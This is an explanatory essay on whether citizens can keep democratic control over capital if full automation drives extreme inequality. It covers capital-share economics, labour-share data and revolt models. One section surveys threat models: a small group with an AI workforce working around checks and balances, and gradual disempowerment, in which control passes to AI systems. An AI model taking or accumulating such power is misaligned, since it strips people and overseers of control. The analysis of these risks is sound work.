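# Whether Democratic Control over Capital Can Survive Extreme Inequality Caused by Advanced AI

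## The question and the terms it needs

Democratic control over capital is citizens' effective power to decide how a society uses its capital and who receives the income from it. Capital means everything productive besides human labour, such as machines, data centres, software and land, along with the financial claims on those things. Citizens exercise this power through votes, taxes, regulation and sometimes ownership. Most people get most of their income from work, and states have long depended on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

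Advanced AI could end that dependence. If machines did all the work, income would go to whoever owned the machines, and people who owned little would rely on the state to tax those owners or govern what they owned. It is an open question whether a state would remain accountable to people whose work it no longer needed.

### The exchange of winter 2025–26

The current debate took shape around *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast. It revived the economist Thomas Piketty's thesis that inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless strong redistribution or a shock, such as a large war, interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because more capital made workers more valuable and so raised their wages. But they argue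 that once machines can replace workers altogether, this effect will stop, and inequality will grow without limit unless governments worldwide tax capital heavily and progressively. In a note recommending the essay, Patel wrote that he and Trammell saw no obvious solution.

They were more hopeful about politics. As long as democracy lasts, they argue, full automation should make redistribution easier. Society would no longer have to let people keep large earnings to encourage hard work, and people tend to regard income from inherited capital as less deserved than income from effort. They also think it "should be feasible to retain democratic control of the state" after labour has become comparatively useless. People can have power because production needs them or because they can destroy things, and the ability to destroy may stay widespread after production has stopped needing most people.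 They compare this with physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work and which people now get by going to the gym. They do not think democracy would survive by default, because someone would have to design a similar substitute for the power people used to get from work.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dos Capital* that the problem lay in the assumptions, from which the economics followed easily. He said several of them were implicit: that humans keep owning most of the capital, that everyone respects property claims of any size, and that a working human government can impose taxes that people pay. He could not tell whether Trammell and Patel meant that government to be a democracy.

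Mowshowitz expected that if meaningful democratic control over capital persisted while inequality became extreme, there would be massive redistribution, including taxes on the largest fortunes or outright confiscation. If democratic control did not persist, the future would depend on whoever had taken control in practice. On this view, the design of the tax matters much less than who can impose it. Mowshowitz doubted that voters would be able to impose it after they stopped being a source of economic or military power.

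He also reported, with approval, an objection from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit. Kulveit holds that the human share of capital will go to zero, and so will the human share of useful capacity for violence. Humans then can no longer use threats to bargain, and they lose control over the state too. A comment beneath Trammell and Patel's essay, by Kulveit or one of his co-authors, gives part of the reasoning. Humans control the state because human minds run it, its soldiers and police are human, people can revolt, and there are elections. The commenter expects the state to become less dependent on humans in all these ways at roughly the same time as labour's share of income falls. As for destructive power, biological weapons mostly endanger people, so they endanger a state less the more it runs on machines.

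Poverty is not the main issue in this dispute. Mowshowitz thinks that in a world that rich, a very small tax could keep every living person in great material comfort. Unlike Patel, he does not regard unequal wealth as a problem in itself, but he accepts that people are often right to fear it because wealth turns into power. Trammell and Patel want to spread what they call "real power" as well as income.

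Most economic models do not address that issue. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) examines the essay's claims about labour income and the capital tax, which economists can analyse using supply and demand. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, acknowledged this limit when he and Trammell spoke to Patel in June 2026: "We don't have any political economy in any of our models."

### What the terms mean

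Trammell and Patel's plainest examples of capital are the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. Readers who hear the word as "money" tend to misread the whole debate, a confusion that the essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* tries to correct by pointing to factories and data centres. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all economically valuable work.)

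This definition also counts AI systems and robots as capital. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, objects that the category may not fit AI, because AI systems might multiply like capital but make decisions, learn and invent like workers, and might even own themselves. Classing AI as capital is therefore a convenience, and it leaves open who or what will direct the machines.

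The labour share is the fraction of total income paid for work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. Patel puts the labour share at about 60% and notes that it has stayed near that level for a very long time.

Full automation means that machines can do every economically valuable task as well as people and more cheaply. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, in which unaided machines do every such task better than humans. Neither definition rules out human work, and Trammell and Patel stress that people may still have jobs and even very high wages. But production no longer requires human workers. For example, a singer might earn a good living because audiences like human singers, but a government facing a singers' strike would still have its power stations, factories and army.

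The singer has an income but very little leverage. Leverage is the ability to make those who rule worse off, by withholding something they need or by doing harm. It differs from a legal right, because a citizen may have the right to vote but no way to make a defeated government leave office. The right then depends on someone else's willingness to enforce it.

A political settlement is the working arrangement among powerful groups about who rules, who pays and who receives. Constitutions and tax codes record only parts of it, so two countries with the same constitution can have quite different settlements. A settlement lasts only while the groups that could overturn it prefer to keep it.

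### Four things that control can mean

People who agree that citizens should control capital may have very different arrangements in mind. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main proposals by how much control each would give citizens.

In the weakest form of democratic control over capital, citizens own no capital but elect policymakers who can tax and regulate firms that do business in their territory. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, gives citizens no control beyond that vote. This worries Imas, who told Patel that if people depend on a cheque and cannot work, their basic needs are at the mercy of whoever holds office.

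A state can also own capital through a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of assets it holds for its citizens. The fund lets the state act as a shareholder as well as a lawmaker. If a firm moves abroad, the state may lose the power to tax it but keeps its shareholder votes and dividends.

Citizens could also own capital individually, with voting rights attached. Trammell and Ho put universal basic capital in this category, meaning income-earning assets that the state gives to each citizen. Owners receive the dividends directly and vote at shareholders' meetings themselves. How much control they have depends on the kind of share, since firms can issue shares without votes, and lawyers could invent shares that let small holders veto certain decisions.

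Physical control of the machines is the most extreme option. Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some valuable equipment fitted with a device that lets its owner direct it, shut it down or destroy it. Citizens could then shut down their capital much as strikers withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho concede that a "kill switch" might sound cartoonish and that a badly made one would carry immense risks. They include it to show what control would look like if it did not depend on an official or a company register.

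Trammell and Ho caution that these arrangements cannot be ranked perfectly from less control to more. A democratic state that used its wealth fund's votes aggressively might give citizens more say over firms than they would have as millions of scattered small shareholders. Taxes, state funds and private shares also all require someone to enforce the law against an owner or manager who would rather ignore it, whereas a citizen who holds a working switch needs no such enforcement until someone tries to take the switch away.

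### The argument in premises

The pessimistic case combines claims that different writers defend. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Ruling groups let ordinary people vote, and share income with them, because ordinary people have leverage.
2. Under full automation, the leverage that people have through their work goes to zero.
3. Their coercive leverage, which rests on force or the threat of force, goes to zero as well.
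4. Owning capital does not replace the leverage they have lost.
5. Elections, courts and welfare states do not last once the people they serve have no leverage.

Therefore citizens lose democratic control over capital.

The opening premise concerns why democracies exist and what keeps them going. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* offers one version as a hypothesis: industrialisation gathered workers into cities and large organisations, where they could strike effectively, and modern states came to need many ordinary people to pay taxes and fight wars. The post admits that no single accepted theory identifies which of these developments caused democracy.

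The premise about work requires more than a falling labour share, because a small group of workers can earn little and still be able to halt production. Restrepo (2025) models an economy with AGI in which computers take over all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that is essential for growth, and any work left exclusively to humans is supplementary. In this model, labour's share of income converges to zero, and a strike would not hold back growth. Trammell and Patel accept this part of the argument and describe attempts to steer technology so that labour permanently remains a bottleneck as hopeless.

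They disagree with the pessimists about force. They think the ability to do damage could remain widespread, and that a society could, with some imagination, turn it into a say over laws and resources. Kulveit replies that useful capacity for violence passes to machines along with everything else.

The pessimists make two separate points about ownership. The first is that many people own too little for it to matter, which wider distribution could in principle fix. The second applies even to people who own a lot. Kulveit observes that a property right often amounts to a row in a database that a state or a corporation runs, and that its enforcement rests ultimately on the state's monopoly on violence. If that is right, shares are worth having only as long as whoever controls that force chooses to honour them.

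The last premise is distinct from the first, since someone could accept that leverage won people the vote and still deny that they would lose the vote if they lost the leverage. Trammell and Ho take roughly this position. Developed countries already make large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour they do not value highly, and such transfers could continue indefinitely. Pessimists answer that a ruler who makes a promise under pressure need not keep it once the pressure has gone, which political economists call a commitment problem.

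The argument holds only if people have zero leverage from any source. People who could still strike, fight or withhold property that rulers need would have something to bargain with. If supporting everyone would cost the owners of a very rich economy almost nothing, even slight leverage might be enough to secure an income. Securing a say over the capital itself would take much more leverage.

### Control by a few people or by AI systems

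Citizens could lose control to a small group of other people or to the AI systems themselves. Writers on both sides of the debate sometimes treat these as the same outcome, although the evidence and remedies for each differ.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how automation lowers the value of human labour, and how a small group with a huge AI workforce could then seize power over existing institutions. The group may not need a coup. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought thinks such a group might simply work around checks and balances that evolved for human speeds and abilities. Elections would still take place but might no longer matter. Mowshowitz expects that most groups in this position would redistribute something, let inequality among humans approach its maximum, and want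 to stay in control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about control by AI systems, which Mowshowitz treats as the default outcome. In this scenario, firms and governments hand over one decision after another because those that refuse fall behind, so no AI has to plan a takeover. Trammell told Patel that once AI-run political systems become much more efficient than the alternatives, they will probably tend to out-compete them.

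The difference matters most for the rich. If a few people end up in control, they are likely to be owners of capital, and giving every citizen shares and votes is at least a relevant response. If control passes to AI systems, the human share of capital shrinks, and today's investors and their heirs lose their position along with everyone else. Dividing the human share more equally would not stop it from shrinking.

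People might live well in either case, at least for a time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Mowshowitz uses "charity" for any income that people without leverage still receive, whether from a government or a private donor.

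## Why full automation would concentrate income and ownership

Trammell and Patel's forecast of ever-growing inequality depends on capital becoming able to produce without workers. Income would then go to the owners of capital, and capital ownership is far more concentrated than pay.

### Why accumulation has limited itself

So far, most capital has needed people to use it. A carpenter gains a lot from a first hammer and very little from a third. As owners accumulate capital, each extra unit earns them less, while wages rise because each worker has more equipment and produces more. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to a few people who hold all the oases in a desert and sell the water. Any one of them earns more by digging another oasis, but if they all dig until the desert becomes a swamp, water gets so cheap that their combined income falls and the people who use the water gain.

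How far returns fall depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. In Albrecht's example, relative wages rise by 10% and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is 2.

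The standard formula for an economy with a constant elasticity, which Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, apply to twelve rich countries, is:

Y = A [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. If competition pays capital and labour what the last unit of each adds to output, then:

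capital share = αK^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]

When σ is below 1, capital and labour are gross complements, ρ is negative, and the capital share falls as capital per worker grows. When σ is above 1, they are gross substitutes, ρ is positive, and the share rises. When σ is exactly 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case), the share stays constant.

Suppose capital initially receives a third of all income. Capital per worker then rises tenfold or a hundredfold, while technology and the number of workers stay the same. In the table, the starting wage is set to 1.

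| Capital per worker | Capital share, σ = 0.5 | Capital share, σ = 2 | Wage, σ = 0.5 | Wage, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5% | 61% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 83% | 2.2 | 4.0 |

With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.5, a tenfold rise in capital per worker cuts the return on each unit of capital, relative to the wage, by a factor of 100. Owners have ten times as much capital per worker, but their income relative to workers' income falls to a tenth of what it was. With an elasticity of 2, the relative return falls only by a factor of about 3, so owners' income relative to workers' income roughly triples.

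Wages rise in both economies. Once capital has grown a hundredfold, they are higher in the one where machines easily replace workers, because output there has grown sixteenfold. A shrinking labour share therefore need not make workers poorer, but it does make production less dependent on them. If everyone in the σ = 2 economy stopped working, machines alone would produce 11% of normal output before capital grew and 69% after it had grown a hundredfold. In the σ = 0.5 economy, output would fall to zero however much capital there was.

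### Piketty's thesis and the evidence against it

Piketty starts from the fairly uncontroversial claim that the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor and earn higher returns. He found, for example, that larger American university endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010, and that the largest earned unusually high ones. But these differences make income inequality spiral upward only if capital's share of income holds up as capital accumulates. In the standard model, that requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1.

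Most estimates are lower. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) pools 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and puts the long-run US elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Autor and Kausik estimate 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other countries combined, though the second figure is imprecise. Even these estimates may be too high. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. Correcting for publication bias (some results are more likely to be published than others) and two methodological problems lowers the average to 0.3.

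Trammell and Patel add some indirect evidence that capital and labour have been gross complements. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, as they would if labour were the scarce input. And if capital could already grow without more workers, better technology should have kept raising the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. They say Piketty's only evidence for easy substitution is that Britain and France had relatively little capital in the mid-twentieth century and that capital's share was low then too. If the two were gross complements, scarcer capital should have earned a larger share. They suggest that heavy regulation, or the room for rebuilding after the wars, could explain why it didn't.

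Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, challenged Piketty's thesis using the national accounts of the seven largest advanced economies since 1948. He measured capital's share after subtracting depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out and obsolete equipment, because owners can spend only what remains. Housing's part of this net share rose from roughly 3% to 9% of income, while the part from the rest of the private sector fell from 23% to 20%. The whole long-run increase therefore came from housing, which had become scarcer and more expensive, and this does not fit well with an account based on ever more abundant capital. Rognlie also points out that Piketty's argument requires the elasticity *net* of depreciation to exceed 1, which is a harder test because the net elasticity is always lower than the gross one.

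Piketty has a partial defence. According to Equitable Growth's *Discussion of Matthew Rognlie*, he notes that the rate of profit has stayed near 4–5% a year but takes no position on why. The cause might be easy substitution of capital for labour, rent-seeking by the rich, or a social structure that treats this rate as fair. Low elasticities of substitution do not rule out the last two.

Economists estimated all these elasticities in economies where machines could do only some of the work, so they provide little evidence about an economy where machines can do all of it.

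### What full automation changes

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* models the change with two linked formulas of the kind above. The outer one combines physical capital, including computers and robots, with the instructions that direct it. These are gross complements, since neither is much use without the other. The inner formula combines human thinking (H) and AI into a total supply of instructions (S):

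S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

If ω is negative, AI is a tool that people use. Its share of income then tends to zero even if it becomes enormously abundant, while people keep a stable share. If ω is positive, AI can supply every essential instruction without people. The paper assumes that AI grows faster than human thinking, so in this case the human share tends to zero. It also allows for an intermediate period when AI can fully take over some essential tasks but others still need a person.

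In this model, the main winners may be the owners of hardware rather than the owners of AI software. A developer can copy software almost instantly onto whatever hardware is available, but chips and robots take time to build. Hardware therefore becomes the bottleneck, and its share of income gradually approaches 100%.

The effect on inequality depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They originally gave 0.83 for wealth, but changed it after its source went offline.) About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as the capital share approached 100%.

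But people do not all hold the same mix of assets. Real estate, usually their own home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer 50% of Americans, and an ordinary house does not help produce computers, robots or energy. Company shares stand to gain much more. The wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer 50% own 1%. Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.9 for share ownership from those figures by assuming equal holdings within each group, and they think the true value is well above that. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

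Income gaps between countries would probably become more persistent too. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment and techniques that make their plentiful labour more productive. If labour adds little to production, they can no longer catch up this way, and each country's income stays roughly in proportion to the capital it starts with. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that inequality within a country is the same whether the missing income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems.

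### How unequal returns and saving compound

If everyone in an automated economy saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, inequality would settle at a very high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. Small differences in returns would push it higher.

Suppose everyone reinvests all their income. One group starts with 10% of the wealth and earns 12% a year, while everyone else earns 10%. After t years, the ratio of the group's wealth to everyone else's is:

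(0.10 / 0.90) × (1.12 / 1.10)^t

The group holds about 40% of all wealth after a century and about 80% after two. A difference in saving has almost the same effect. If everyone earned a 10% return, but the majority spent a fifth of their income and the group spent nothing, the group would hold 41% after a century. Who these savers are at the start doesn't matter much, because people who keep saving eventually become the rich.

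Such differences exist today, but they are limited because people without an inheritance can save out of wages, entrepreneurs can become richer than old families, and heirs sometimes squander what they inherit. Under full automation, people would earn almost no wages, and AI systems owned by existing investors would do the work of entrepreneurs. Trammell and Patel think squandering would then be the only remaining limit on family fortunes, and that the wealthy would increasingly use trusts to prevent it.

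The prospect of automation could also start a race to save before it arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a case in which AI replaces all human labour on an uncertain date, and each household receives control of AI labour in proportion to its wealth on that date raised to a power λ. A household twice as rich as another gets twice as much AI labour if λ is 1, and four times as much if λ is 2. Households save more to get ahead, and when λ is 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. Because every household saves more, they all consume less without gaining a larger share. The model unrealistically assumes that every household has the same forecast of when AI will arrive, and households with no savings could hardly compete.

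### Private markets and the Anthropic listing

Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns mainly because of what they call the "privatization of returns". New firms often do most of their growing while private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. In the United States, private firms held 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in things like unpublished technology. Large investors can pay to investigate these properly, but small investors cannot, so they will pay less for a share.

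Anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of Anthropic, the leading AI developer that makes the Claude models, so the simplest version of the claim, that ordinary savers cannot buy into these firms, no longer holds for Anthropic. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, reported that the company listed on 19 November and sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. The price rose 17% by the end of the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

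The claim about *returns* is better supported. On these figures, Anthropic was already worth around $1.5 trillion at the offer price, and the offering covered only about 5% of the company. Nearly all the growth in its value up to that point had gone to people who held shares while it was private, apart from whatever the public owned indirectly through listed companies that had invested.

The listing also suggests that Trammell and Patel may underrate how strongly the need for capital pushes firms to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A firm with commitments that large has a strong reason to raise money from the general public as well as from large investors, but only while the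 public still has substantial savings. Trammell and Patel expect fewer firms to list once a handful of investors hold nearly all wealth, and a listing in 2026 cannot show whether they are right.

### Objections to the forecast

Albrecht's main objection is that capital's share of income could rise without reaching 100%. It could level off at 70% or 80%, for example. To reach 100%, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital must keep growing without limit relative to labour. Such growth requires that returns never fall below what savers demand, however much capital already exists.

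Depreciation makes that harder. Savers want perhaps 3–5% a year for waiting, plus enough to cover the value their machines lose. Rapid progress makes AI a better substitute for workers, but it also makes existing hardware obsolete sooner. If equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, new capital has to earn 33% a year indefinitely. An elasticity above 1 guarantees a floor on returns, but in the σ = 2 example above that floor is a third of the starting return, which might easily be too low.

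Trammell and Patel would accept much of this, and they cite an estimate that AI chips already lose 30% of their value a year. But they expect interest rates in an automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. Whether they are right depends on physical questions, such as how quickly a robot factory could produce enough to replace itself. Chips should also hold their value longer if hardware eventually stops improving so fast. Albrecht gives good reason to doubt that making capital easier to substitute for labour would automatically reduce labour's share of income to zero. But inequality would still be extreme if capital received 80% of income and ownership followed today's pattern. Workers would keep some income and perhaps some leverage, and the leverage matters more for democratic control.

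He also argues that the proposed remedy would hurt workers. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, a tax on capital leads them to build less of it until the pre-tax return rises enough to offset the tax. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but savers could still spend their money instead of investing it. Mowshowitz replies that the state can give the revenue to workers, so their incomes would depend on these payments as well as on wages. Lower wages also matter less as wages become a smaller share of people's income.

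Another objection is that a falling labour share can raise wages. The average wage equals the labour share times output per worker, so it rises if automation increases output per worker by proportionally more than it cuts the share. Autor and Kausik estimate that in the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. They attribute roughly 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the declining share. The result assumes competitive markets and does not apply to declines caused by monopoly power. For a given amount of capital per worker, the wage is also zero when the labour share is zero, so past some point further automation lowers pay unless capital grows fast enough to offset it. Autor and Kausik warn that if workers do not own much of the capital, the political dangers could extend to the stability of democratic governments.

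People may also always prefer humans for some things, such as sport, performance and perhaps restaurant service. As machine-made goods become cheap, buyers could spend a growing part of their budgets on whatever still needs a person, and the labour share could even rise. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Trammell and Patel accept the logic but reply that their forecast can hold even if such jobs survive, as long as buyers see a machine-made version as a reasonably close substitute and do not keep shifting their spending towards the human one. No one can now measure how people will spend in an economy many times richer, so this objection remains open. Even if it is correct, such spending would protect workers' incomes more than their leverage.

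The economist Tom Holden, whose response Mowshowitz reports, questions whether wealth is the right thing to measure. He argues that inequality in consumption is what matters, and that a state could reduce it by taxing consumption without discouraging investment. The compounding example above gives this some support, since everyone else's wealth grows nearly 14,000-fold in a century even as the favoured group's share rises to 40%, and that would pay for a great deal of consumption. Trammell and Patel agree that a consumption tax can equalise how much people are able to spend, but object that the same few people would still own the machines and hold the power that comes with them.

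### Where things stand at the end of 2026

American workers' share of income is at or near a record low on the most widely quoted measures. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) cites Commerce Department figures for pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output. It says 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. That is not yet certain. Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind* gives the official figure for the first quarter as 51.0%, and DiSalvo and York's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* gives 50.4% for the second. Unless the government has revised those figures down, the fourth-quarter share would have to be below about 49% for the full-year share to be less than half.

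The more familiar measure of the labor share comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It covers only nonfarm businesses, about three-quarters of the economy, and counts part of self-employed people's income as pay. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that this measure fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026, with most readings since 2010 between 54% and 57%.

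On both measures, the owners of capital receive only part of the income that is not counted as pay. DiSalvo and York, economists at the Tax Foundation, a think tank, break down each dollar of gross domestic income. Almost 17 cents covers depreciation, about 10 cents goes to taxes on production, imports and corporate profits, and nearly 7 cents is the income of proprietors and partners, which mixes pay with profit. Only about 17 cents is clearly capital income. Employee pay is 68.3% of *net* private income, compared with about 69% in the late 1940s and 75% in the 1970s.

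They conclude that labour's share has made a "round trip". That is a fair description of employee pay, but by their own figures, income that clearly comes from capital has risen from about 13% of net income to 22.6% over the same period. Farmers and other proprietors lost the share that capital gained. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared argues that the recent decline is significant even after correcting for measurement bias, because it happened when low unemployment should have given workers a good bargaining position. Net figures are the better guide to who can spend what, but Rognlie's distinction suggests using gross figures to judge how much production depends on workers.

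There is little sign that AI caused the decline in labor's share of income. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that the share held near 63% through the late twentieth century and began a sustained fall in the early 2000s. The drop since the pandemic resembles those in earlier business cycles, and it happened within industries rather than through a large shift of output towards industries that employ few people. Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026) reports the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that recent productivity gains predate AI.

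Automation has gone furthest in software. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) takes that figure from a securities filing and reports that the company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic is an unusually early adopter of its own product. In the model above, software work is in the middle period, where AI does some tasks alone and others still need a person.

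Automation of physical work is further behind. In a trial described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. General-purpose language models are less reliable at controlling robots. The best model that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) completed 61 of 100 attempts at simulated tasks. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests that a shortage of capable robots could temporarily favour manual workers over knowledge workers.

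## Why ruling groups conceded votes and redistribution

The pessimistic case assumes that ruling groups share votes and income with ordinary people because ordinary people have leverage. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson gave the best-known formal version in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argue that rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe feared revolution and could not remove the danger with promises of money alone, so they gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them.

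### Why a promise of money was not enough

The model is easiest to follow in the notation of Acemoglu (2026), *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lectures that came after Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the original paper. A rich minority rules and receives a share θ of all income, which equals the capital share only if the minority owns all the capital. Everyone else divides the rest. These citizens cannot vote, but they can revolt. A revolt permanently destroys a share μ of output, after which the citizens divide what is left and the minority gets nothing.

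Each year, citizens can organise a revolt with probability q. Otherwise, a revolt would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one. Everyone learns whether citizens can organise a revolt that year, the elite sets a tax whose revenue is divided equally among everybody, and the citizens decide whether to revolt.

The elite faces a commitment problem because it sets the tax at zero when there is little threat of revolt. Citizens know this, so when the elite offers generous transfers under threat of revolt, they expect the transfers to stop once the threat has passed.

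Suppose the elite makes up 10% of the population and takes 60% of income, a revolt would destroy 40% of output, and the state can tax up to half of all income without harming the economy. Citizens get 40% of income if nothing changes, 60% of the original total after a revolt, and 65% if the state taxes at the maximum rate every year, so they would accept permanent redistribution. But suppose they can credibly threaten revolt only one year in ten, and people value next year's income at 95% of this year's. Transfers made only in the years when revolt is possible are then worth no more to citizens than a permanent 44% share of income. They therefore revolt, although both sides would have preferred a lasting deal.

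The elite can avoid a revolution by giving citizens the vote. The majority then sets the tax every year, including years when it could not revolt. The elite keeps 35% of income instead of losing everything. Acemoglu describes this as turning de facto power, which people have only while they can force an outcome, into de jure power, which they hold by law.

The elite is less likely to extend the vote when the threat of revolution is more frequent. If citizens in the example could revolt about four years in five, the elite would make transfers so regularly that it could prevent a revolt without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the vote. They suggest a related explanation for South Korea and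 Taiwan, where governments that feared communist revolution redistributed farmland, about half of it in South Korea and a quarter in Taiwan. Both countries then stayed relatively equal and did not become democracies until much later.

An elite might also pay in quiet years to protect its reputation, because citizens would otherwise revolt at the next opportunity. Acemoglu shows that this lets the elite credibly promise more redistribution, but only if citizens expect another opportunity to revolt. As q, the probability of such an opportunity, falls to zero, so does the tax that the elite will keep paying in quiet years. If automation permanently ended the threat of revolt, these transfers would end too.

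In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, the vote lasts only because they assume that nobody can take it back. They dropped this assumption in a later paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, where the rich can mount a coup against a democracy that taxes them. In that model, very unequal societies are less likely to remain democratic and may move in and out of democracy. In France, for example, the revolution of 1848 won the vote for all men, but new restrictions took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year.

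### When revolt pays

Without redistribution, citizens together receive a share 1 − θ of income. After a revolt they receive 1 − μ of the original total. They prefer to revolt if:

1 − μ > 1 − θ, which simplifies to θ > μ

Citizens gain from a revolt when the elite's share of income is larger than the share of output that the revolt would destroy. This condition does not involve strikes, so in this model the leverage that wins concessions comes entirely from force. Full automation would not affect that leverage unless it changed θ, μ or the citizens' ability to revolt.

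The basic model also assumes that every revolt succeeds. Suppose instead that a revolt succeeds with probability p, and that rebels who fail lose all their income. Revolt then pays if:

p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ, or p > (1 − θ)/(1 − μ)

The table gives the lowest chance of success at which a revolt is worthwhile. The last column adds a punishment for failure. For each citizen, the punishment is as bad as losing a further half of what they would have if the citizens split the economy's total income equally.

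| Elite's share of income (θ) | Revolt destroys 30% | Revolt destroys 70% | Revolt destroys 30%, with punishment for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | never pays | 83% |
| 80% | 29% | 67% | 58% |
| 95% | 7% | 17% | 46% |
| 99% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 43% |

If Trammell and Patel are right about where the capital share is heading, and ownership stays concentrated, the lower rows of the table are the relevant ones. When a revolt destroys 30% of output and failure brings no further punishment, the required chance of success falls from about 71% to about 7% as the elite's share rises from 50% to 95%, because people with almost no income have little to lose.

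Extreme inequality therefore strengthens the motive to revolt, but machines that do the work of soldiers and police could remove the means to revolt by lowering p. The outcome depends on whether citizens' share of income or p falls by a larger proportion. If citizens' share falls tenfold, from 50% to 5%, p must fall more than tenfold to make revolt less attractive than before.

But a stronger motive to revolt does not give citizens more bargaining power. To prevent a revolt, the elite must offer them a lasting share of income of at least p(1 − μ), which does not depend on θ. If a revolt would destroy 30% of output, the elite must offer at least 56% of income when the revolt has an 80% chance of success, 7% when it has a 10% chance, and 0.7% when it has a 1% chance. Citizens in a very unequal society might therefore be willing to revolt with little chance of success, yet settle for a small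 payment and no say over the machines.

### What the model leaves out

With the penalty for failure in the last column, the chance of success required for revolt never falls below about 42%, however unequal the society becomes. The finding that desperate people will revolt even with a tiny chance of success therefore holds only if those who fail lose little more than their income.

The formula also treats every unit of income as equally valuable, although an extra dollar matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one. If the value of income rises only with its square root, the 7% threshold becomes 27%. The formula also includes only shares of the economy, not its size. If the economy grew a hundredfold, a 5% share would give citizens ten times what half of today's economy gives them, and people that comfortable might not risk their lives for more.

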